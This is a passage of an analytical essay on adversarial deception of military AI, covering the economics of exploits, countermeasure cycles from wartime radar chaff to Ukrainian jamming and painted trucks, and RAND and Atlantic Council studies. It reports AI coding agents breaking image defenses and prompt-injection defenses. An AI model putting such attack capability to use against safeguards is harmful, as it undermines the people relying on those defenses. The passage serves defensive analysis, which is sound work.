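Finding a new exploit has so far also required skilled people. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms break image defenses far better than people can by hand, but someone has to write and adapt the code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, can do this work. The best group of agents broke 87% of the defenses presented as tidy exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code.

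An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the test, which used 24 exercises from a self-study course and 51 real implementations from 46 papers. The agents received the code and 1,000 pictures to alter. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level, which is easier to achieve than the near-zero accuracy that human experts have often reached.

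The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in model fees. The cheapest model broke 6 of the 51 real defenses, at a little over $4 for each one broken. Many failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated software library. The best agent in that version got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form, computed gradients for 22 and broke 11. The final version reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defenses. That model is now more than a year old, so current agents can probably do better.

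Newer results suggest the same. *Claudini* (March 2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes coding assistants that broke three recent defenses against prompt injection and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models in its ability to develop exploits. Their paper covers ordinary software, so it is only indirect evidence about recognition models.

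### Break-even at two uses

If automation cut the development cost in the notional case from $2 million to $50,000, the attacker would break even after 2 uses instead of 68.

Such a large cut is far from certain, because agents can write attack code, but someone still has to obtain the defender's model and test designs on real vehicles. If those tasks account for $1.5 million of the $2 million, even free attack code would lower the break-even point only to 51 uses.

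If the cost fell to $50,000, a more robust model would delay the attacker much less. Halving the chance of success would raise the break-even point from 2 uses to 4, compared with 68 to 138 at the higher cost. The defender would have to make each use unprofitable on its own, for example by making failures expensive. At a 30% success rate, once a failure costs the attacker more than about $42,000, the average use loses money and reuse adds to the loss.

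### Patches and exposure

Defenders can copy patches as easily as attackers copy exploits. Footage from any one drone can help engineers train a model to recognize a pattern. They can then load the model onto every drone of that type, although updates may take time to reach the front.

Each use also gives the defender a chance to notice the exploit. Suppose that each use has a probability $q$ of exposing the exploit and that the defender then counters it at once. The attacker gets $1/q$ uses on average, so the exploit loses money if

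$$q > \frac{pV-u}{F}$$

| Development cost | Uses needed to break even | Chance of exposure per use that makes the exploit unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 68 | above 1.5% |
| $500,000 | 17 | above 5.9% |
| $50,000 | 2 | above 59% |

A defender can therefore easily make a $2 million exploit unprofitable by exposing about one use in 67. If the exploit cost $50,000, the defender would need to expose more than half of all uses. This is possible in principle because 70% of uses fail in the notional case, and every failure may leave footage of an oddly painted truck. But for more than four in five failures, engineers would have to recognize the pattern and counter it immediately.

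An attacker can also avoid early exposure by saving the exploit and using it everywhere at once. If 500 painted trucks set out on the same night, the attacker earns an average of $12.75 million after paying the full $2 million for development, and a patch the next morning comes too late. The crews would have to keep the painted trucks out of sight until that night. The plan is also risky because identical drones tend to make the same mistakes, so the pattern may hide nearly all of the trucks or hardly any.

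Running two different models in the fleet reduces that danger. If a pattern works 30% of the time against one half of the drones and 15% against the other, the attacker's break-even point rises from 68 uses to 91 at the higher development cost, but only from 2 to 3 at the lower one. The defender also has to train and patch two models.

### Automated testing for defenders

Cheaper attacks also make testing cheaper. The defender already has the model and its training data, which the enemy must steal or imitate, so an attack agent that costs a few dollars per attempt may help the defender first. *Claudini* argues that automated attack should be the minimum test for any new defense, and *Locks Tested Without Burglars* recommends testing with coding assistants before claiming robustness. In the Go experiments, searching for attacks took most of the computation, so Tseng and colleagues expect a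 faster search would let them train against many more of them.

However, finding an exploit helps the defender only if engineers can fix the weakness behind it. They can often remove a bug from ordinary software by rewriting a few lines. But KataGo learned to defend against the rings in its training games and still lost to rings of other shapes. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. A truck crew, however, isn't restricted to a limited set of moves as a Go player is.

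## Countermeasure cycles in electronic warfare and machine vision

An exploit is worthwhile only if the attacker can use it often enough before the defender counters it. Armed forces have more than eighty years of experience with this race in electronic warfare, the contest over radar, radio and navigation signals. Zhang and colleagues use the radar contest of the Second World War as a reference point for military AI. They conclude that armed forces should be quick to notice that the enemy has defeated a system, withdraw it, and issue a replacement.

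### Foil strips over Hamburg

By 1943 Germany's defense against night bombers depended on radar. Long-range Freya sets gave early warning, and the more accurate Würzburg sets aimed anti-aircraft guns and guided night fighters toward the bombers. The British countered with bundles of paper strips backed with aluminum, code-named Window and now called chaff. A strip half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects the signal strongly. The Würzburg worked at 53.6 cm, so the British cut the strips to about 27 cm. A cloud of strips produced so many echoes that operators could not pick out the real aircraft. In this example, the bomber crews were the attacker and the radar operators were the defender.

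Both sides understood how Window worked long before either used it. The British chiefs of staff approved it in April 1942 but soon withdrew permission because they feared that German bombers would copy it. *Düppel considerations*, an article based on a wartime German document, reports that a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action against the strips ("Düppel" in German) on 29 October 1942. It also reports that in January 1943 a test station at Werneuchen suggested using the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when it bounces off something moving.

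On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, each dropping one bundle of radar-reflecting foil strips a minute. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, ground controllers lost track of the bombers, and only 12 aircraft failed to return.

The first effective German reply needed no new equipment. Fighter pilots flew to the city under attack and looked for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights, a tactic called Wild Boar. A German officer had proposed it in April, and a unit for it already existed when the first strips fell. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of an official history, describes the tactic's success over Berlin on 23 August, a month after Hamburg. Crews trained to hunt by radar also joined in, and one radar operator recalled that radar "had nothing to do with our success that night". Eight nights later,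 German aircraft dropped white flares above the bombers to light them up.

On 10 August, less than three weeks after the first use of Window, engineers at Werneuchen demonstrated a technical reply called Würzlaus, which used the Doppler effect to separate fast aircraft from drifting strips. On 11 September they showed an improved version and a second device, Nürnberg. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* explains that Nürnberg let operators hear the flutter that a turning propeller adds to an echo. Both devices still had to reach the radars in the field.

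Late in 1943 Germany also began to field a night-fighter radar with a wavelength of more than three metres, and 27 cm strips had little effect on it. The British learned how to jam it only after a German crew landed in England by mistake in July 1944.

The British were changing their methods as well. On 22 September they sent 29 aircraft to fake an attack on Oldenburg while more than 700 bombed Hanover, about 80 miles away. Their loss rates in 1943 show how the advantage moved:

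| Raids | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, before Window | about 6% |
| Hamburg, first night with Window | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, all three night raids with Window | 2.4% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3 September | 6.3% |
| Hanover, 22 September, with the decoy raid | under 4% |
| Raids by 500 or more aircraft, early October | about 5% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of Window, because the targets differed. Berlin lay much deeper in Germany than Hamburg, so fighters had more time to find the bombers. Over all the major raids on Germany from late July to mid-November, the British lost 4.1% of their aircraft, compared with 4.7% in the previous campaign. Window probably reduced losses by more than this difference of 0.6 percentage points, because Arthur Harris, who led the bomber force, had warned in April that losses would rise without it.

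### What decided the cycle

Window filled the defenders' radar screens with false echoes, so they could see immediately, without statistics, that the radars had stopped working. They developed countermeasures quickly because they had started work before the strips fell. Without the earlier work on the Doppler effect, they would have been much less likely to demonstrate a countermeasure within three weeks.

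Changing tactics also restored some protection before new equipment could. Wild Boar was a different way of finding bombers, but it did not make the Würzburg radar work again. A defender can therefore recover from a deception without fixing the system that the attacker deceived.

The same race took place within single nights. On 29 September German controllers sent their fighters to Bremen while 352 bombers attacked Bochum, 120 miles away, and only 2.6% of the bombers were lost. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, argued that the deception had worked because the raid lasted less than half an hour, so the bombers were leaving by the time the controllers understood their mistake. Harris concluded instead that a convincing deception could protect a large raid too. The chapter on the Canadian bomber crews supports Jones's view, since losses were usually lower on small, short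 raids in early October. In either case, a deception that fools the defender for an hour can be good enough if the attacker needs only thirty minutes.

The decision to hold Window in reserve is harder to judge. In July 1943 Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that using it since April would have saved 230 British bombers and only 16 German ones. Secrecy had also lost most of its value, because a British intelligence report had concluded in October 1942 that the Germans understood the principle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007) quotes Harris scorning the idea of withholding a device "for fear of giving him something he doesn't already have".

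The delay did have one advantage, because when the British finally used Window, they had a large force ready and used it on every aircraft at once. At the earlier loss rate of 6%, they would have lost about 141 bombers in the three Hamburg night raids, which involved 2,355 flights. They lost 57, so they saved roughly 84 bombers in a week, before Germany had demonstrated any technical reply. A few aircraft dropping strips in 1942 would have saved far fewer and might have given Germany an extra year to prepare.

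On the other hand, Germany was less able to respond in 1942. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Germany's capacity for radar research that year was a tenth of Britain's. From mid-1943, the number of German scientists and engineers working on high-frequency research grew to more than 3,000. Waiting may have let the British use Window on more aircraft, but against an enemy that could counter it sooner.

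### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has restarted this kind of contest on a large scale. Janes, a defense intelligence company, compares it to earlier cycles of measure, countermeasure and counter-countermeasure.

According to the Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*, Ukraine received American Excalibur artillery shells in March 2022, and their satellite guidance made them accurate enough to use in cities. They worked well for about a year, but by March 2023 they had suddenly started to miss because Russian jammers were overloading their receivers with noise or false information.

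In that case, Russia was the attacker, and the year is how long it took to field a deception that worked. The length of the defender's exposure depends on the other half of the cycle, from the first unexplained miss until the shells hit their targets again.

To drone crews, the change could seem much faster. Euromaidan Press reports the account of a Ukrainian officer whose unit met almost no jamming near Donetsk in late 2022. One of its Mavics, a small Chinese commercial drone, survived for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, in another region, and had trouble with three Mavics within two weeks. The problem was probably there when the unit arrived, so those two weeks show how quickly the unit discovered it, not how quickly Russia had developed its jammers. The account does show that a countermeasure can spread unevenly, so that a system fails in one sector while crews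 elsewhere still trust it.

The cycle has since moved to drones that intercept other drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* describes long-range attack drones with a rear-mounted jammer meant to disrupt Ukraine's interceptors. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister played down the change, and an American analyst called the early results mixed.

### Striped trucks and tires on aircraft

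The painted trucks of 2026 may be the start of a similar cycle in machine vision. They appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that one of the drones involved is the American-made Hornet, which costs about $6,000. Its operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, says a human always authorizes the strike.

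If so, the paint could stop the software from flagging the truck in the first place, or make the drone lose the truck during its final approach. The first matters more when one operator oversees several drones and can't watch all the video. An operator who does look at the right video will probably see the truck more easily than before. Business Standard relays claims that such conspicuous paint may help human observers, especially in open terrain, and may have little effect on thermal cameras.

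Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. Such a detector would ordinarily rely on cues like forest-green paint and the letter Z, which Russia uses as an invasion symbol. Todd Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Once engineers have retrained the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, crews can change the paint and restart the cycle.

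That may already have happened, since the swirling pattern appeared soon after the stripes. But the photographs do not show why the crews chose it. The crews may have been responding to a Ukrainian update, or trying different designs before they knew whether the first one worked. Brave1 would say only that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting.

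None of these accounts includes a measurement of the paint's effect. The experts explain why the paint could work, but nobody has published how often drones detect striped trucks compared with plain ones, or how long retraining took. By contrast, both sides could judge Window's effect the next morning by counting the missing bombers.

An earlier Russian measure raises the same problem. In 2023, photographs showed tires on the wings of parked military aircraft. The following year, Schuyler Moore called this a classic example of concealment from software and said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings. She gave no figures either. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently as decoys to draw missiles onto empty concrete. With a decoy, the defender may at least discover the mistake by inspecting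 the crater.

### A simulated cycle with radar images

A RAND experiment provides numbers for one full turn of the cycle, though only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from many radar echoes collected as the sensor moves. They trained a detector to find vehicles in these pictures and identify each as one of ten types. The attacker's tool was a corner reflector, a cheap, portable metal object that sends radar signals back toward their source. A reflector only a foot (30 cm) wide can look as bright on radar as an object of 500 square metres.

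The researchers measured mean average precision, a score that rewards a detector for drawing an accurate box around each vehicle and naming it correctly.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the center of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining recovered 24 of the 25 points lost to the reflectors. Random placement had no effect, so the attacker gains nothing by scattering reflectors around a landscape. Reflectors also create bright spots that simple software can find, which might prompt the defender to send a drone with a camera. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the tactic a poor choice.

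The result is good news for defenders, but it covers only one countermeasure to one deception. The researchers tested the retrained detector only on reflectors in the position it had learned to handle, not on larger ones, which they expect could hide a scene completely. An attacker who learned of the retraining might switch to larger reflectors, and retraining cannot help a detector find a vehicle that leaves no trace in the image.

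The same report divides the defender's response into stages, based on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop that the American strategist John Boyd devised:

| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Notice that someone is deceiving the model | Highly variable |
| Develop a software patch, another countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Install a software update | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

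The first stage has no typical length because it depends on luck, on how often people check the model's output, and on whether statistical alerts pick up a change. The other estimates are judgments rather than measurements. If they are right, software has removed much of the delay that slowed Germany's replies in 1943, when engineers had to build equipment and deliver it to each radar, but faster installation helps only after the defender has noticed the problem.

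### How long the defender is exposed

A simple model connects these delays to the cost claim. Suppose that a new deception appears every $D$ days, that the defender needs $T$ days to counter it, and that the attacker uses it $r$ times a day. As long as $T$ is no longer than $D$,

$$\text{share of time exposed} = \frac{T}{D}, \qquad \text{uses per deception} = rT.$$

If a new deception appears every 30 days and countering it takes 10, the defender is exposed a third of the time. At 10 uses a day, the attacker gets 100 uses from each deception. In the notional case used earlier, where an exploit costs $2 million to develop and breaks even at the 68th use, the attacker makes an average profit of $950,000. If the defender counters the deception in 5 days, the attacker gets only 50 uses and loses $525,000. The defender has to counter it within about 6.8 days to make the exploit unprofitable.

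The response time includes both noticing the deception and fixing the model. If each use has a probability $q$ of alerting the defender, who then needs $t$ days for the fix, the attacker gets on average

$$N = \frac{1}{q} + rt$$

uses. With $q$ = 2%, the defender needs 50 uses, or 5 days, to notice. A 5-day fix allows another 50, for a total of 100. Checking twice as much video, so that $q$ rises to 4%, lowers the total to 75. So does halving the time for the fix. Neither is enough to make the exploit unprofitable, but doing both reduces the total to 50.

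Cheaper exploits leave much less time. The next table shows the longest response that still makes an exploit unprofitable, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Development cost | At 10 uses a day | At 100 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 6.8 days | 16 hours |
| $500,000 | 1.7 days | 4 hours |
| $50,000 | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

RAND estimates that developing a patch takes days to weeks, so a defender might meet the deadline for a $2 million exploit at 10 uses a day and, with luck, the one for a $500,000 exploit. The other deadlines are too short. A crew that switches from stripes to swirls has probably spent far less than $50,000 on the new design, so retraining alone would come too late to make it unprofitable.

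An attacker with a stock of ready patterns can release a new one as soon as the defender counters the last. The defender is then exposed all the time, even if it takes only 5 days to counter each pattern. But each pattern costs $2 million and still gets only 50 uses, so the attacker loses money on every one. The defense would fail the robustness standard completely but meet the cost standard.

A defender can also prepare countermeasures in advance. Engineers could paint captured trucks in many patterns, train a model on them, and install it when the first truck with such a pattern appears. That would cut the response time from weeks to hours, much as the early work on Wild Boar helped Germany. The preparation is wasted if the enemy chooses a pattern that the new model handles no better than the old one.

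### How far the analogy with radar holds

German engineers used the Doppler effect to distinguish bombers from foil strips by their speed, a difference the British could not easily remove. A bomber has to keep moving to stay in the air, while foil strips slow down almost as soon as they leave it. Würzlaus therefore worked against slow strips of any shape or number. The protection had limits, because an aircraft flying across the radar beam shows little Doppler shift, and later jammers could bounce a signal off the strips to imitate a moving target. But these countermeasures required new tactics or equipment, and cutting the foil differently was not enough.

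A detector trained on photographs has no comparable guarantee. It learns whatever helps it separate trucks from other things in its training pictures, which may include dark-green paint. A truck runs just as well with black and white stripes, so the crew can remove that cue by repainting it at almost no cost. If engineers then train the model to treat stripes as a sign of a military truck, the crew can remove that cue by repainting the truck again.

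Some features are harder to change or hide. A moving truck has a hot engine, a certain size and wheels that leave tracks, so a thermal camera or a radar that measures speed may offer something closer to the Doppler reply. A learned model that uses these sensors could still rely on superficial details in their images, and crews can hide heat behind insulation or imitate it with a decoy. Even so, changing how a truck looks to several sensors at once should cost more than repainting it.

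Radar engineers could also get test data more easily, by dropping foil strips over their own test site and seeing the result on a screen. Germany was studying the strips this way months before Hamburg. A recognition model needs labeled pictures, and the most useful ones show trucks it failed to detect. The software does not flag these pictures, so someone has to search the stored video for them or learn from another source that the trucks were there.

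Engineers can partly make up the shortage by painting their own vehicles. Filming 20 trucks for a minute each at 30 frames per second produces 36,000 pictures, well beyond the thousands that Humphreys mentions. But the pictures would show only 20 trucks, and neighboring frames are almost identical. Adding stripes to existing pictures by computer gives more variety, but the digital stripes may look different from real paint under mud and dust. The weak results of many printed patches suggest that such differences can matter a lot.

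New training data can also create new mistakes. De Cubber warns that a model trained on military buses should not start detecting school buses. Ukrainian drones search roads that civilian trucks also use. A model that learns to recognize any vehicle with bold markings might find more Russian trucks but also flag a delivery van with a striped advertisement.

The largest difference is in what a patch protects against. Zhang and colleagues write that once a defender has detected an attack, updating the model is often trivial, but the update protects only against "that specific example". Retraining KataGo on ring positions and image networks on universal patterns likewise left them vulnerable to new variants. Adversarial training protects against a whole range of changes, but only partly, and only when the changes stay within the budget set in training.

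An incomplete patch can also leave the old pattern worth using. Suppose the defender's update arrives after 5 days and cuts the paint's chance of success from 30% to 5%. In the notional case, each further use still earns $4,500 after costs. The attacker was $525,000 short of breaking even when the update arrived, and would recover that amount after 117 more uses, or about 12 days. To make further use unprofitable, the defender would have to push the chance of success below 0.5% or make each failure expensive.

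## When even a rare successful deception is unacceptable

The cost claim works best for deceptions that each gain the attacker a modest amount, such as hiding a truck. Some targets are so valuable that an attacker would spend almost anything for a small chance of success. In other cases, the deception harms people whose losses the break-even condition omits, or the attacker benefits even if the deception fails.

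### Ten million dollars per attempt

Suppose that fooling the software that defends a capital ship, such as an aircraft carrier, gives an attacker a 0.1% chance of sinking it, and that this is worth $10 billion to the attacker. The average gain from one attempt is

$$0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

dollars, so the deception is worth up to $10 million per attempt, even though it fails 999 times in 1,000. If an attempt costs $100,000, the defender has to cut the chance of success to 1 in 100,000 before the attacker starts losing money. At that point, the cost standard is about as hard to meet as the robustness standard.

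An attacker who can afford only one attempt might still stay away even if attacks bring a gain on average, because that one attempt may fail. A large state can pay for many attempts, so a single failure is less likely to deter it.

Money is an even poorer measure when the target is a nuclear warning or command system. An attacker who hides missiles from a warning system could gain the chance to strike first, and one who creates a false alarm could provoke a launch. RAND's *How Might AI Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report based on workshops held in 2017, records that many experts worried about an enemy subverting even a very capable AI. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a scenario in which commanders launch strikes on advice from AI assistants that someone has fed wrong information.

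### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When the attempts are independent, the chance that $k$ of them all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, that chance grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
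| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,302 | 90% |

If each attempt costs $1 million, an attacker who tries up to 693 times and stops after a success has an even chance of winning $10 billion and spends at most $693 million.

A defender who wants to keep the risk of any successful deception over 1,000 attempts below 1% has to hold the chance of success per attempt to about 1 in 100,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent tests with no failures. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of attack tested.

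The formula can be badly wrong if the attempts affect one another or share a cause. The next table compares four simple cases, each with a 0.1% chance of success on the first attempt.

| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 9.5% |
| The same exploit either always works or never does | 0.1% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points each time | 99.5% |
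| The defender learns, and the chance halves each time | 0.2% |

An attacker who repeats one exploit against identical copies of a model may be close to the second row. An attacker who can practise in private on a captured system is closer to the third. The fourth row applies only if the defender notices the failures and responds before the next attempt.

### Harm to people outside the contest

If a deception leads a weapon to strike civilians, their injuries appear on neither side of the break-even condition.

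In the notional truck case, the attacker loses $525,000 on a paint pattern that the defender counters after 50 uses, so the defense meets the cost standard. But suppose one use in ten makes the drone hit a civilian car instead of the truck. Drones will have hit five cars before the defender counters the pattern. Making the paint more expensive might discourage the next attacker, but it doesn't help the drivers who have already been hit.

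A defender could add a separate limit on harm, such as refusing to use a weapon if the expected number of wrongful strikes is too high. Raff and colleagues already give more weight to mistakes that do more damage, though their calculation counts damage to the defender. A rule that protects civilians has to count harm to them too, whether or not the attacker profits.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how armies combine military intelligence with commercial and public information to make their decision-support systems more useful. An attacker who corrupts that information may want only to fool a targeting system, but could also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

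### Attackers who gain from being caught

Some attackers want a crisis, or want commanders to stop trusting their own systems, and care little about the target. For them, even a failed deception can be useful once the defender discovers it. If a success is worth $V$ and a discovered failure is worth $W$, the average gain from an attempt is

$$pV + (1-p)W$$

An earlier example treated each failure as a $20,000 loss to the attacker. Suppose instead that each failure gains the attacker $20,000 because of the distrust it causes, while a success is still worth $100,000. With a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker gains $20,080 per attempt on average. A perfectly robust model would reduce this only to $20,000. Neither robustness nor a higher chance of exposure solves the problem, because the attacker profits from news of the attack.

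RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some indirect evidence that distrust is worth exploiting. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, players acting as US policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that used public anger about AI to cause unrest. The players concluded that hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. The games were about public opinion, so they don't show how easily a commander would lose confidence in a recognition model.

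An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how one false report can bring two countries close to a confrontation, even when nobody intends to deceive. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an American intelligence analyst asked a chatbot what a Chinese ship was carrying. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

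Commanders believed the report, and according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined it more closely and stopped the operation. The story rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the responsible US command did not immediately comment. If the account is right, an attacker who wanted to cause a crisis would have needed to plant only one convincing error.

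### Two studies of attacks on military AI

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how such attacks could affect strategic stability. RAND Europe carried out the study for the British foreign ministry. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating.

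The researchers worked through five scenarios. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarizes what they found:

- **Credibility.** If allies and enemies believe that Britain's AI systems are vulnerable, its defense becomes less credible to both, whether or not the belief is true.
- **Escalation.** Attacks on AI may favor the side on the offensive. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems, an attack on the conventional part could accidentally affect the nuclear part.
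- **Trust and attribution.** A model can fail on its own or because someone attacked it, and the two are hard to tell apart. States may therefore blame each other wrongly. As the technology spreads to groups other than states, finding the culprit becomes harder still.

RAND wants governments to treat these attacks as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. It recommends stronger systems with fallback options, more expertise outside specialist teams, information sharing among allies, and a review after every serious incident. It also wants governments to raise the subject in international forums and to agree on red lines, responses and ways to communicate with rivals.

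Kunertova (2026) takes a calmer view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, published in March by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist as a partner in the study. She drew on a literature review, expert interviews, an off-the-record workshop and a set of future scenarios. She concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, though an attack can do more damage once forces depend on AI to see, decide and act.

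The workshop participants considered a mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They favored responding first with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered it unacceptable to detonate a nuclear weapon over NATO territory to disable electronics. In their view, the target, damage and casualties determine how far a conflict escalates, and the use of AI does not by itself lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

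The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Kunertova also warns that commanders may be unable to tell interference from a system failure, and that this raises the risk of accidental escalation. Neither study measured how often attacks succeed or lead to escalation. RAND's scenarios illustrate what could happen, and the workshop recorded one group of experts' views on one hypothetical attack.

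Their advice differs more sharply. RAND favors clear red lines and open channels, which should make misunderstandings less likely. Kunertova wants NATO members to agree among themselves on when to respond, but to keep the precise thresholds and the workings of their sensitive AI systems secret. An enemy would then struggle to estimate the cost of an attack. This form of cost imposition, through uncertainty, might deter an attacker who wants a quick profit, but it does much less to deter one who wants confusion. The secrecy could also leave a rival unsure which actions are safe in a crisis.

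Whether existing remedies work on these vulnerabilities matters more than whether the vulnerabilities are new in kind. In the scenario that Kunertova considers most plausible, good cybersecurity habits and reliable power supplies keep the risks manageable. Those measures can stop an intruder from stealing a model's weights or poisoning its training data, but they can't stop a painted vehicle from fooling a camera, because its crew never enters the network. Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that although intelligence officers have always faced deception, no ordinary trick would make one of them mistake a turtle for a rifle.

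### Human judgment and independent evidence

The most direct way to limit the damage from a fooled model is to have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. Danks recommends this because the changes that fool models usually don't fool people. It would help most with the civilian car, if the operator sees the video and has time to stop the drone.

Checks can catch a false nuclear alarm quickly. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a 1979 incident in which someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack exercise outside the headquarters of North American air defense. Aircraft took off, but built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

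Independent evidence can also reduce the expected value of attempting a deception. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of fooling a camera and an independent 1% chance of fooling a radar, the chance of fooling both is 0.001%. If success would gain the attacker $10 billion, requiring both reduces the expected value of an attempt from $10 million to $100,000.

This works only if the sources are independent. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI tool summarizes a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose a response. The officer sees three reports that agree, although all of them come from one invented event. Recognition models that share an encoder are not independent either.

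Requiring the camera and the radar to agree before the system raises an alarm also helps an attacker who wants to hide, because hiding from either one is enough. With the same probabilities, the chance of success rises to about 1.1%, and an attempt is worth about $110 million. The defender can avoid this by letting either sensor alert people but requiring support from both before anyone takes an irreversible step.

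People cannot check everything. Danks notes that the world almost certainly produces too much surveillance data for human analysts to review, so they see only what the software selects. If the software never flags a hidden missile launcher, they have nothing to review. Some sensors process images on board and pass on only the results, so the original image may no longer exist by the time someone wants to check it. The crew of a ship under missile attack may also have too little time to judge the evidence.

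When an attacker stands to gain a very large amount, human review and independent evidence are therefore an adequate defense only if there is time to use them. They can stop the attacker from turning a false alarm into a war, but not from causing distrust, because catching the deception may itself spread distrust.

### People can be deceived too

Taking AI out of a warning system would not make deception impossible. The 1979 alarm didn't involve a learned model. The experts Kunertova consulted considered people the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, ahead of its data, algorithms and computing power, because of phishing, manipulation and biased thinking.

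This is a good reply to anyone who would ban AI from high-stakes work just because an enemy might fool it. The fair comparison is between the whole system with AI and the whole system without it. If people fail at the same task more often than the model does, removing the model increases the risk.

But this does not show that raising attackers' costs is enough. If an attempt to deceive a human officer also has a 0.1% chance of gaining $10 billion, its expected value is also $10 million. People also differ in ways that copies of a model do not, so a deception that works on one officer may not work on the others.

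### Keeping some tasks from AI

A defender can also choose not to use AI for tasks where a single deception would be unacceptable. EFF, an American digital-rights organization, argues that militaries should avoid some uses of machine learning until researchers better understand the attacks and how to defend against them.

Withholding certain tasks from a model protects civilians most fully. An army could let the model search open ground for vehicles but bar it from choosing targets on roads that civilians use. Some military targets on those roads will escape as a result.

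Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is not enough. Danks points out that AI may still process the surveillance on which people base that decision, so an attacker can mislead them by corrupting what the AI reports. A defender could keep AI out of warning systems as well, but would then lose its ability to sort large amounts of data. A compromise is to let AI flag possible threats while keeping other evidence that does not pass through it.

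Withholding tasks from a model is a poor defence against an attacker who wants an army to distrust it. Such an attacker succeeds if a few deceptions, though quickly exposed, persuade the army to abandon a useful system. Practised fallback procedures, which both RAND and Kunertova recommend, are a better defence, because a force that can work without the model for a day has time to find out what went wrong. If the attacker wants two states to fight, RAND's communication channels are the most relevant remedy, because they let one government ask the other about an alarm before responding to it.
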